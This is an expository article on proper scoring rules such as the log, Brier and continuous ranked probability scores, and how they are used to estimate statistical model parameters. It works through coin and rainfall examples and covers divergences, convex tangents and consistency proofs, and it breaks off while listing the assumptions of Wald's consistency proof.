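# Estimating Model Parameters with Proper Scoring Rules

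## Probability forecasts, scores and the estimation problem

A scoring rule assigns a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain gets a higher score if it rains than if it stays dry. The rule is *proper* if no other forecast gives a forecaster a better expected score than the probabilities she actually believes. Meteorologists developed such rules to check forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe.

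Statisticians also use proper scoring rules to fit models. A model with unknown parameters gives a different forecast for each setting of those parameters, so one can score every setting on existing data and keep the one with the best average score. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) extends the argument about honesty to this case: under a strictly proper rule, the expected score is best if and only if the model's distribution equals the true one.

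### The model and the scoring rule

The estimation problem starts with n observations, y_1 to y_n. In the simplest setting, they are independent draws from a single unknown distribution Q, the data-generating distribution. The statistician proposes a *parametric model*, which is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The parameter may be one number or several. For example, in the family of normal distributions, θ consists of the mean and the standard deviation. The model is well specified if Q belongs to the family, meaning that Q equals P_θ at some true value θ₀, and misspecified otherwise.

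The aim is to recover θ₀ from the data. This is impossible if two values of θ give the same distribution, so Bücher, Segers and Staud (2025), in *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data*, make the usual assumption of identifiability, which means that different parameters give different distributions.

A scoring rule S(P, y) assigns a number to the forecast distribution P when the outcome is y. The expected score S(P, Q) is the average of S(P, Y) when Y comes from Q, so the forecast sits in the first slot and the truth in the second. The rule is proper if

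S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and *strictly* proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly so, honesty is one of the best policies but perhaps not the only one.

Both properties hold relative to some class of distributions, and the class can be small. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (2026) defines propriety only for members of the model, requiring the expected score to be best at the true θ, whichever θ that is. This is enough for a well-specified model, but the wider definition is useful when Q may lie outside the family.

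The sign of a score is a convention. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward, so higher is better, and the formulas below do the same. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) treats it as a loss and also writes the truth before the forecast in S(P, Q). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that most of the more recent literature uses losses. Changing the sign and minimising instead of maximising does not change the estimates.

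### Three scores

The **log score** is the logarithm of the probability, or the probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened:

S(P, y) = log p(y).

With natural logarithms, a 0.7 forecast of rain scores log 0.7 = −0.357 if it rains and log 0.3 = −1.204 if it does not. For a continuous quantity, p(y) is a density, so a standard normal forecast (mean 0, standard deviation 1) scores log p(1) = −1.419 when the outcome is 1. The score falls to minus infinity as the probability of the actual outcome shrinks to zero.

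The **Brier score** applies to a yes/no event. Code the outcome y as 1 or 0, let p be the stated probability of a 1, and take

S(P, y) = −(p − y)².

The same rain forecast scores −0.09 on a wet day and −0.49 on a dry one, and no forecast can score below −1. With more than two categories, the score is minus the sum of the squared gaps for all categories. This formula also works for two categories, but gives twice the score of the shorter one.

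For a real-valued outcome such as rainfall in millimetres, the usual choice in meteorology is the **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and set against it the step function that is 0 below the actual outcome y and 1 from y upwards. Then

CRPS(F, y) = −∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The CRPS integrates the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x" over all thresholds x. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 0 mm and 2 mm of rain, and 1 mm falls. Between 0 and 2 mm, the forecast distribution function is 0.5, while the step function for the outcome is 0 below 1 mm and 1 from there on. The gap is 0.5 throughout, so its square is 0.25, and integrating over the 2 mm gives a score of −0.5. If 10 mm had fallen, the score would have been −8.5.

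The log score cannot tell those two days apart. The forecast gave no probability to 1 mm or to 10 mm, so the log score is minus infinity on both. Gneiting and Raftery count this sensitivity to distance among the attractions of the CRPS. Another is that it comes in the units of the observation, and for a forecast that names a single value it is just minus the absolute error. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ the integral has a closed form,

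CRPS = σ [1/√π − 2φ(z) − z(2Φ(z) − 1)], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The standard normal forecast with outcome 1 scores −0.602.

### A coin that lands heads with probability 0.7

Whether a rule is proper is a question about averages, and a biased coin is enough to see how it works. Let the true probability of heads be 0.7 and let the forecaster state p. Her expected log score is

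0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is positive below p = 0.7 and negative above it, so the peak is at the truth. Her expected Brier score is −0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p², and multiplying out turns it into

−0.21 − (p − 0.7)².

The first term is the part of the loss that no forecaster can avoid, because the coin is random. The second term, called the *divergence* for this score, is the extra loss from misstating the probability, and it is zero only at p = 0.7.

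The *linear score* is the stated probability of the outcome that occurred, p for heads and 1 − p for tails. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, the expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1.

| Stated probability of heads | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.210 | 0.580 |
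| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.250 | 0.660 |
| 1 | −∞ | −0.300 | 0.700 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and is evaluated with the linear score should therefore report a probability of 1, so the rule is improper. Gneiting and Raftery show that the problem extends beyond coins, using an outcome with a standard normal distribution. Forecasting the true density gives an expected linear score of 0.282, while a uniform forecast between −0.5 and 0.5 gets a higher score of 0.383, even though most outcomes fall outside that interval.

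Strictness also matters, because a rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not identify the true probability. A rule that scores 1 when the outcome given the higher probability occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper. With this coin, forecasting the true probability gives an expected score of 0.7, the highest possible, but so does forecasting any other p above 0.5. The rule can therefore recover only which side of the coin is favoured.

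### From forecasts to estimates

To estimate θ, replace the forecaster with the model and the expected score with the average over the data. The *optimum score estimator* is the parameter value that maximises

(1/n) [S(P_θ, y_1) + … + S(P_θ, y_n)].

Authors who work with losses call it the minimum scoring rule estimator. It can be expected to work because, with plenty of data, the average score at each θ is close to the expected score, which is highest at θ₀ under a strictly proper rule. A proof takes some care because the average must be close to its expectation at all parameter values simultaneously.

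The log score gives the familiar *maximum likelihood* estimator. The sum of log p_θ(y_i) is the logarithm of the product of the p_θ(y_i), and for independent observations that product is the likelihood, the probability (or density) of the whole sample under θ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n do not change which θ maximizes the likelihood.

The same method can fail for the coin if it uses the linear score, which is improper. In any sample with more heads than tails, the average linear score is highest at p = 1. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, increasing the number of tosses therefore makes it more certain that the estimate will be 1.

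The log and Brier scores both give the sensible estimate, the observed share of heads. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through an example of this in forecasting, not estimation. Rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. If a forecaster has to give the same probability on all ten, her best choice is 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.42 on Brier's two-category scale, compared with 0.44 for a forecast of 0.2. On the one-term reward scale, the scores are −0.21 and −0.22. The average log scores are −0.611 and −0.639, so the log score also ranks 0.3 above 0.2.

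Any strictly proper score would give the same estimate, 0.3. Dawid and Musio describe the average score as an expected score under the *empirical distribution*, which puts weight 1/n on each observation. For ten days with three wet ones, this distribution gives a wet day probability 0.3. The expected value of a strictly proper score is highest only when the forecast equals the distribution used to compute the expectation. A model that allows every p from 0 to 1 includes p = 0.3, so that value gives the highest average score.

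The scores give different parameter estimates when the model cannot match the data exactly. Suppose 100 pairs of coin tosses produce no heads in 20 pairs, one head in 20 and two heads in 60. The model treats the tosses as independent with a common probability p of heads, so it gives the three results probabilities (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². No p reproduces shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because a 60% probability of two heads requires p near 0.77, and the probability of no heads is then only about 5%.

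Maximum likelihood gives an estimate of 0.70, the overall share of heads. The Brier score, in its three-category form, gives about 0.80. At 0.70 the model's probabilities are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.49, and their squared differences from the observed shares sum to 0.073. At 0.80 the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the sum falls to 0.042. The log score is still better at 0.70, because moving to 0.80 more than halves the probability of no heads, which occurred in a fifth of the pairs. If the counts had been 9, 42 and 49, which the model can match, both scores would have given 0.70.

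The choice of score matters only when the model restricts the forecasts, as nearly every useful model does. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) calls the choice largely insignificant when the model is well specified, since every strictly proper score then leads to the true parameter in the long run. In a finite sample, however, the observed frequencies rarely fit even a correct model exactly, so the estimates still differ, and some scores give larger errors than others. When the model is wrong, the estimates may differ however much data there is. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) treats imperfect fit as the general case and studies how the choice of rule changes the fitted parameters. Gneiting and Raftery see this as an opportunity to pick a score that suits the scientific problem.

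### Where the idea came from

Scoring rules grew out of a practical worry at the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier had seen that forecasters could find it easier to study the grading system than the weather. He wanted a grade that gave them no reason for "hedging". I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and John McCarthy's work followed in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the problem was how to pay a weatherman for his advice in a way that motivates him to reveal his actual subjective probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, while Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

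Statisticians were meanwhile developing the estimation side of the theory without the vocabulary of scoring rules. Abraham Wald proved in 1949 that the maximum likelihood estimator converges to the true parameter, and Gneiting and Raftery observe that his proof relies on the strict propriety of the log score. V. P. Godambe published work on estimating equations in 1960, and the matrix that measures an estimator's precision is named after him. In 1964 Peter Huber studied *M-estimators*, which optimise a sum of terms, one per observation, and need not come from a likelihood. In 1969 Johann Pfanzagl rigorously proved consistency for what he called minimum contrast estimators, a class that includes the optimum score estimator.

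The two lines of work met in the 2000s. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in the first version of their report, set out optimum score estimation as a general method and noted that its main appeal, fitting the score to the problem, had apparently only just begun to attract attention. Philip Dawid and Steffen Lauritzen showed in 2005 that any proper score yields an unbiased estimating equation, as the likelihood does. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, built a theory of estimates, tests and confidence regions on that result. They also noted that proper scores differ from the rest of Huber's much larger class because the choice of score does not depend on the model. A statistician who has chosen a score therefore has an estimator for every parametric model, as with maximum likelihood.

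## How a proper score measures the gap between two distributions

In the coin example, the expected Brier score had two parts: −0.21 for the randomness of the coin and −(p − 0.7)² for the forecaster's error. Every proper score splits this way. If the forecast is P and the truth is Q, the *divergence* is the expected score that the forecaster loses by stating P instead of Q,

d(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q).

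A score is therefore proper exactly when its divergence is never negative, and strictly proper when the divergence is also zero only when P = Q.

Even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of −S(Q, Q), because the outcome is random. This is the *entropy* of Q, written H(Q), and it measures how hard Q is to predict under the chosen score. The expected loss from any forecast P is H(Q) + d(P, Q). Sign conventions vary, and Gneiting and Raftery call S(Q, Q) itself the entropy.

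### The divergences of three scores

For the log score, subtracting one expected score from the other gives

d(P, Q) = Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log p(y) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)],

with integrals in place of sums for densities. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard quantity in information theory, and the matching entropy is Shannon's. If the true probability of heads is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6, the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) = 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216.

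For the Brier score, an event with true probability q gives a forecast of p the expected score

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

so the divergence is (p − q)², or 0.01 for the same coin. The two-category version of the score doubles this to 0.02. Doubling a score doubles its divergence, but does not change which forecast is closest to the truth.

The CRPS integrates Brier scores over all thresholds x, so its divergence is the integral of the Brier divergence. The forecast probability of an outcome at or below x is F_P(x) and the true probability is F_Q(x), which gives a divergence of ∫ (F_P(x) − F_Q(x))² dx. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.1 between 0 and 1 and agree everywhere else, so the divergence is again 0.01.

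| Score | Entropy H(Q) | Divergence d(P, Q) | Entropy at q = 0.7 | Divergence at q = 0.7, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −Σ q log q | Σ q log(q/p) | 0.611 | 0.0216 |
| Brier | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² | 0.210 | 0.0100 |
| CRPS | ∫ F_Q(1 − F_Q) dx | ∫ (F_P − F_Q)² dx | 0.210 | 0.0100 |

The figures 0.0216 and 0.01 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but we can compare how each divergence changes as the forecast gets worse. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 and a forecaster calls it impossible. The Brier divergence is still 0.01, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The log score and the CRPS also differ for large errors in a continuous forecast. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal and the forecast has the right spread but the wrong mean. If the mean is off by 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5 and the CRPS divergence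 is 0.27. If it is off by 10, they are 50 and 8.87. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS divergence grows roughly in proportion to the error when it is large.

A divergence can change when the truth and the forecast trade places, so it is not strictly a distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.0226 for a true probability of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.7, but 0.0216 when the two are swapped. The Brier and CRPS divergences are symmetric. For yes/no events, Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician L. J. Savage that any symmetric divergence from a proper score must be a multiple of (p − q)², as the Brier divergence is.

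As Strimmer Lab's lecture notes *Evaluation* point out, the Kullback–Leibler divergence has the advantage of being the only divergence from a proper score that stays the same under every change of coordinates. A statistician therefore gets the same maximum likelihood estimate from fitting a distribution to rainfall as from fitting the equivalent distribution to the logarithm of rainfall. The two estimates generally differ with the CRPS, because the logarithm stretches the gaps between small amounts and squeezes those between large ones.

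### Tangents to a convex function

Any proper score for a yes/no event can be shown on a graph with the true probability q on the horizontal axis and the expected score on the vertical axis. A forecaster who always says 0.6 has an expected Brier score of −0.36 if q = 0 and −0.16 if q = 1. Between these ends, her expected score follows a straight line because it is the average of the two values with weights 1 − q and q. Every other forecast has its own line.

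A forecaster who knows q and reports it has an expected score of G(q) = S(q, q) = −q(1 − q). This is a U-shaped curve that equals 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 and reaches its minimum of −0.25 at q = 0.5. The line for the forecast 0.6 touches the curve at q = 0.6, where both equal −0.24, and lies below it everywhere else. At q = 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the line is at −0.22. The vertical gap of 0.01 is the divergence. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the same picture for losses, which turn it upside down, so the entropy curve is an arch and the divergence is the height of the tangent above it.

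The U-shaped function is *convex*, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line segment joining any two of its points. In general, a score is proper if and only if its lines are tangents to a convex function, each touching the function's graph at its own forecast. It is strictly proper if and only if the function is strictly convex, so its graph has no straight stretches. At a corner, where the graph has no single slope, any line that touches the graph there and never goes above it counts as a tangent.

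In *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, Forbes (2012) credits McCarthy with stating the theorem in 1956 and Hendrickson and Buehler with proving it in 1971. Savage also published a version in 1971, though he called his formula "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery proved the theorem for outcomes of any kind. Their version requires the set of distributions to include all mixtures of its members. It also requires expected scores to be finite, except that a forecast other than the truth may get minus infinity, as can happen with the log score.

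Suppose first that S is proper. For a fixed forecast P, the expected score S(P, Q) is a linear function of Q. Since no forecast has a higher expected score under Q than Q itself, G(Q) = S(Q, Q) is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex. The function for P never exceeds G and equals it at Q = P, so it is tangent to G there.

Suppose the expected score S(P, Q) of each P, as a function of Q, is a tangent at P to some convex function G. A tangent to a convex function never exceeds it, so S(P, Q) ≤ G(Q). The tangent at Q touches G at Q, so S(Q, Q) = G(Q). Therefore S(P, Q) ≤ S(Q, Q), so the score is proper.

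The score is strictly proper exactly when G has no straight stretches. If a wrong forecast P has the same expected score as the true distribution Q when Q is true, the tangent at P also touches G at Q, so G must be straight between them. Conversely, if G has a straight stretch, the tangent at any point inside it touches G along the whole stretch, so the forecast at that point is optimal for every true distribution on the stretch.

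The rule that scores 1 when the outcome forecast as likelier occurs, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. Its G is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms a V, and all forecasts above 0.5 share one line, so they have the same expected score. The linear score has a strictly convex S(q, q), equal to q² + (1 − q)², but it is not proper because its lines cut through the curve. At q = 0.7, the curve is at 0.58 and the line for a forecast of 1 is at 0.70. A score with a convex S(Q, Q) is therefore proper only if its lines are also tangent to the curve.

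The theorem also gives a recipe for new scores. Choose any convex G on the interval from 0 to 1 and read off the heights of its tangent at the two ends:

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens, and  S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not.

The recipe gives the Brier score when G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the log score when G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Gneiting and Raftery also mention G(p) = −√(p(1 − p)), which other researchers have linked to boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. This G gives a score of −½√((1 − p)/p) if the event happens and −½√(p/(1 − p)) if it does not. For the coin, the divergence between 0.7 and 0.6 under this score is 0.0112.

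### The separable Bregman family

The gap between a convex function and its tangent is called the *Bregman divergence*, after the mathematician who introduced it for optimisation problems in 1967. For yes/no events, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the divergences of proper scores are exactly the Bregman divergences. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) derives the corresponding identity for general distributions, in which the expected score is G(Q) minus a Bregman divergence.

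When there are many possible outcomes, G has to be a convex function of a whole distribution, and such functions can be hard to work with. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a simple way to build them. Take a convex function ψ of a single number, apply it to the probability of each outcome, and add up: G(P) = Σ ψ(p(t)). The resulting *separable Bregman score* is

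S(P, y) = ψ′(p(y)) + Σ [ψ(p(t)) − p(t)ψ′(p(t))],

where the sum runs over all outcomes t, and its divergence is

d(P, Q) = Σ [ψ(q(t)) − ψ(p(t)) − ψ′(p(t))(q(t) − p(t))].

Each term in the divergence is the gap at q(t) between ψ and its tangent at p(t), so no term is negative. For continuous outcomes, the sums become integrals over densities.

If ψ(s) = s log s, then ψ′(s) = log s + 1. Each bracket in the score reduces to −p(t), so the brackets sum to −1 and the score is log p(y). Taking ψ(s) = s² gives 2p(y) − Σ p(t)², which is the Brier score for several categories plus the constant 1. Its divergence is the sum of the squared differences in probability. Other powers of s give the density power score, which statisticians use to limit the effect of outliers.

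The choice of ψ determines how much each observation counts in the fit. Setting the gradient of the average score to zero gives an equation like the one for maximum likelihood, except that each observation has weight sψ″(s), where s is its density under the model. For the log score the weight is 1, so a very improbable observation counts as much as a typical one. For ψ(s) = s² the weight is 2s, which is small for improbable observations. In *On minimum Bregman divergence inference*, Purkayastha and Basu (2020) first chose the weight 1 − exp(−s/β), which falls to zero as s does and never exceeds 1, and then solved for the convex function ψ that produces it.

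Many proper scores are not separable. The *spherical score*, p(y)/√(Σ p(t)²), comes from the convex function √(Σ p(t)²), which the square root prevents from splitting into a sum with one term per outcome. With more than two outcomes, the CRPS is not separable either, because it compares cumulative probabilities and so depends on the order and spacing of the outcomes, which do not affect a separable score.

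### Why a plain average is enough

Ideally, a statistician would choose the θ that minimises d(P_θ, Q), but she does not know Q. With the divergence of a proper score this turns out not to matter. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

d(P_θ, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P_θ, Q).

S(Q, Q) is unknown, but it is the same for every θ, so leaving it out does not change which θ is best. S(P_θ, Q) is an expected score, and the average score over the sample estimates it without bias at each fixed θ. Maximising the average score is therefore a way to minimise the divergence from the truth without estimating Q.

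This works because S(P, Q) is linear in Q. If 40% of days come from a wet season with distribution Q₁ and 60% from a dry season with distribution Q₀, the expected score of a fixed forecast P is 0.4 S(P, Q₁) + 0.6 S(P, Q₀). A sample of n observations is also a mixture, with weight 1/n on each observation. Forbes includes linearity in the second argument in the definition of a scoring rule.

The squared difference between densities shows what happens to each piece. Multiplying out,

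∫ (q − p_θ)² dy = ∫ q² dy − 2 ∫ q p_θ dy + ∫ p_θ² dy.

The integral of q² does not involve θ. The integral of q p_θ is the mean of p_θ(Y), so the sample average of p_θ(y_i) estimates it. The integral of p_θ² depends only on the model, and one can calculate it for any θ, although this is difficult for some models.

Dawid and Musio describe the estimator as the θ that minimises the divergence between the model and the empirical distribution. For the CRPS this is true even with continuous data. The average score at θ equals −∫ (F_θ − F_n)² dx minus a term that does not depend on θ, where F_n(x) is the share of observations that are at most x. Maximising the average CRPS therefore fits the model's cumulative distribution to the observed one by least squares. With the log score and a continuous model, the description holds only after dropping S(Q, Q) from the divergence. Because the empirical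 distribution has no density, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from any continuous model is infinite, but the average log score is usually finite and easy to compute.

Without S(Q, Q), the average score alone does not show how good the fit is. An expected Brier score of −0.22 could come from a forecast of 0.6 for a coin with true probability 0.7, or from a perfect forecast for a coin with probability 0.673, which is slightly harder to predict. Comparing two models on the same data avoids this problem because S(Q, Q) cancels from the difference. The comparison can therefore show which model is closer to the truth, and by how much, even when the distance of either one remains unknown.

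Many other measures of the gap between distributions do not have this property. A well-known one is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is

½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dy = 1 − ∫ √(p q) dy.

Squared Hellinger distance has the unknown density under a square root, so its integral is not the mean of a quantity that can be computed from p and an observation. A coin example shows that no proper score has this divergence. For a proper score, the difference d(P₂, Q) − d(P₁, Q) equals S(P₁, Q) − S(P₂, Q), which is linear in Q. Let P₁ be a forecast of 0.5 for heads and P₂ a forecast of 1. With squared Hellinger distance, the difference is 0.707 for a coin that always lands tails and −0.293 for one that always lands heads. If the difference were linear in Q, it would be 0.207 for a fair coin, halfway between these values, but it is 0.293.

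For counts or categories, the observed frequencies can stand in for q, and the Hellinger distance is no harder to use than a proper score. For continuous data, the usual method first builds a *kernel density estimate* by placing a small smooth bump on each observation and adding up the bumps. Purkayastha and Basu list choosing the width of the bumps among the method's main difficulties, along with the density estimate's slow convergence when each observation has many dimensions. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) replaces the kernel estimate with a Bayesian one, but the method still needs an estimate of the density.

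Estimating the density can be worth the extra work. Purkayastha and Basu credit Rudolf Beran with showing in 1977 that minimum Hellinger distance estimation resists outliers and, in large samples, is as precise as maximum likelihood when the model is right. They accept that avoiding the density estimate may make the results slightly less precise. The Hellinger distance is one of the *f-divergences*, which average a convex function of the ratio of the two densities. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Kullback–Leibler is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper score.

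### From decisions to scores

So far the score has come first and the divergence has followed from it. Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, begins one step earlier, with a decision. Someone must choose an action a before seeing the outcome y, and then suffers a loss L(y, a). Let a_P be the action with the smallest expected loss if the outcome comes from P, known as the *Bayes act*. Now grade a forecast P by what happens to a person who trusts it:

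S(P, y) = −L(y, a_P).

This score is always proper because, if the true distribution is Q, a_Q has the smallest expected loss of all actions, including a_P, and so S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q). The entropy is the expected loss under the best action, and the divergence is the extra expected loss from acting on the wrong forecast.

Suppose a fruit grower can pay 0.65 to protect a crop worth 1 from a frost that would destroy it. If the probability of frost is 0.7, protecting the crop costs 0.65 and leaving it exposed costs 0.7 on average. A grower who trusts a forecast of 0.6 leaves it exposed, so the divergence is the extra expected cost, 0.05. A forecast of 0.66 has zero divergence because it leads the grower to protect the crop. The score from this one decision is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts on the same side of 0.65 lead to the same action and the same score.

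Combining many such decisions can make the score strict. If growers' protection costs c take every value from 0 to 1, the forecast of 0.6 misleads only those with c between 0.6 and 0.7, and each loses 0.7 − c. If every grower has a weight of 2, the total loss is the integral of 2(0.7 − c) from 0.6 to 0.7, which is 0.01, the Brier divergence. If the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), the total is 0.0216, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mark Schervish showed in 1989, in a result Gneiting and Raftery also present, that under mild conditions every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted combination of this kind. The log score gives very large weights to decisions with c near 0 or 1, so it is very sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare events.

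Some decisions depend on only one feature of the distribution. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the Bayes act is the mean. As Grünwald and Dawid note, the entropy is then the variance. The divergence is the squared difference between the two means, so the score cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean. Fitting a normal model with this score could therefore estimate the mean but not the standard deviation.

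Dawid also derives an estimating equation and a local measure of distance from the same decision problem. Both describe the divergence close to the truth. If the data come from P_θ, the expected score is highest at θ, so for a smooth score its gradient there is zero. In terms of the estimating function s(y, θ), the gradient of S(P_θ, y), this means that

E_θ[s(Y, θ)] = 0.

We can therefore estimate θ by finding the value at which the sum of s(y_i, θ) over the data is zero. For the coin, the Brier score gives s = 2(y − p) and the log score gives s = (y − p)/(p(1 − p)). Both have mean zero at the true p, and setting either sum to zero estimates p as the observed share of heads, as before.

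Near the truth, the divergence is approximately ½ K (θ′ − θ)², where θ is the true value of a single parameter and θ′ is the forecast value. K is the second derivative of the divergence at the truth, which equals minus the expected derivative of s. With several parameters, K is a matrix. For the log score, K is the Fisher information, the usual measure of how much information one observation provides about θ. For the coin at 0.7, this is 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76, so the approximate divergence of a 0.6 forecast is 0.0238, compared with the exact 0.0216. For the Brier score, K is 2 at every p, and the approximation is exact.

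## Why the best average score settles on the true parameters

An estimator is *consistent* if, for every distance ε > 0, the probability that the estimate misses the true parameter θ₀ by more than ε tends to zero as the sample grows. *Strong* consistency is stricter and requires the estimates to converge to θ₀ with probability 1. Waghmare and Ziegel call propriety the population counterpart of consistency, since it concerns the peak of the expected score. A statistician can compute only the average score, so it remains to prove that the location of its peak converges to the same parameter value.

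### Two candidates

A coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the model allows only two values, 0.7 and 0.6. On heads, 0.7 gets a Brier score of −0.09 and 0.6 gets −0.16, so the true value gains 0.07 on its rival. On tails, the scores are −0.49 and −0.36, and the true value loses 0.13. Its mean gain per toss is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

which is the divergence between the two forecasts. The standard deviation of the gain is about 0.092, nine times the mean, so a single toss reveals very little.

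After n tosses, the total gain has mean 0.01n and standard deviation 0.092√n. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so the true value has the better score in the long run. By the normal approximation, the rival value of 0.6 has the better score with probability 14% at n = 100, 1.5% at n = 400 and 0.03% at n = 1,000. Under the Brier score, the rival does better when fewer than 65% of the tosses are heads. The cut-off for the log score is almost the same, at 65.1%. With 100 tosses, the two scores give different results only if there are exactly 65 heads, when the values tie under the Brier score and the rival is narrowly ahead under the log score.

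The argument extends to any finite list of candidate values. The probability that at least one wrong value scores better than the true one is at most the sum of the probabilities for each wrong value, and all of these tend to zero. But if p can be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many wrong values, and the sum no longer gives a useful bound.

### From a list to a continuum

Write A_n(θ) for the average score of P_θ on n observations and A(θ) for its expected score, S(P_θ, P_θ₀). By the law of large numbers, A_n(θ) converges to A(θ) at any θ that the statistician fixes in advance, provided the expected score is finite. The expected score falls short of its value at the truth by

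A(θ₀) − A(θ) = d(P_θ, P_θ₀).

Strict propriety makes this divergence positive whenever P_θ differs from P_θ₀, and identifiability guarantees that they differ whenever θ ≠ θ₀. The true value is therefore the only peak of A. (If the model is wrong, the peak is at the pseudo-true parameter, the one with the smallest divergence from the truth.)

To finish the proof, suppose that every θ at distance ε or more from θ₀ has an expected score at least δ below the peak. Suppose also that, in a large enough sample, the average score is within δ/2 of the expected score at all θ simultaneously. Then every such distant θ satisfies

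A_n(θ) < A(θ) + δ/2 ≤ A(θ₀) − δ/2 < A_n(θ₀),

so it loses to the true value, and the estimate must lie within ε of θ₀.

*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) writes this last step in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. This required making two conditions precise that an informal argument can leave vague. Identifiability had to give a definite gap δ for each distance ε, and convergence had to be uniform over θ rather than only hold at each θ separately.

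The gap can be missing even when the parameter is identifiable. Let θ take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a forecast of 0.7 for heads at θ = 0 and 0.7 + 0.1/θ at the others. No two values give the same forecast. But if the true value is θ₀ = 0, the Brier divergence of any other θ is 0.01/θ², which approaches zero as θ grows. The forecast with the best average Brier score is the one nearest to the observed share of heads, so 7,040 heads in 10,000 tosses give an estimate of 25. About half of all large samples have a share above 0.7, and in each of those some θ far from 0 scores better than the true value. More tosses move the estimate in those samples further from 0, although the forecast it implies converges to 0.7.

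This cannot happen if the parameter set is *compact* (for ordinary numerical parameters, closed and bounded) and A has no sudden drops at its high points. A(θ) then cannot get arbitrarily close to its maximum while θ stays at least a fixed distance from the true parameters, so the gap is guaranteed.

Convergence at each θ separately may also not be enough. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the expected score is −θ, which peaks at 0. Suppose also that the average score equals −θ plus a spike of height 3 that is 1/n wide and centred at 1 − 1/n. The spike eventually moves past any fixed θ, and from then on the average score there equals the expected score. Yet the highest point is always on the spike, so the estimate converges to 1. The law of large numbers applies to a θ chosen before the data arrive, but the statistician chooses the estimate afterwards and can land on a spike the data produce.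 Coretto's Lean files include a proof of the same point, using functions that tend to 0 at every fixed θ but equal 1 at a value of θ that moves with n.

### Wald's one-sided bound

Uniform convergence is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because an error in the average score matters only if it lifts the score of a distant θ above that of the true value. In the coin example, if the observed share of heads is h, the average and expected Brier scores of a forecast p differ by (0.7 − h)(1 − 2p). This difference is never larger than |h − 0.7|, so convergence is uniform. For the log score, the difference is (h − 0.7) log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so convergence is not uniform. This does no harm, because forecasts near 0 and 1 have very poor average and expected scores.

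Abraham Wald's 1949 proof for maximum likelihood relies on this asymmetry. Wellner (2001), in *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, gives a short modern version. As Coretto points out, such versions use somewhat different assumptions from Wald's own. The proof tracks the advantage of θ over the truth on a single observation,

f(y, θ) = log p_θ(y) − log p_θ₀(y).

Apart from a technical condition on measurability, it needs four assumptions:

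- The parameter set is compact.
- The density is *upper semicontinuous* in θ, so it may jump up at a single parameter value but never down.
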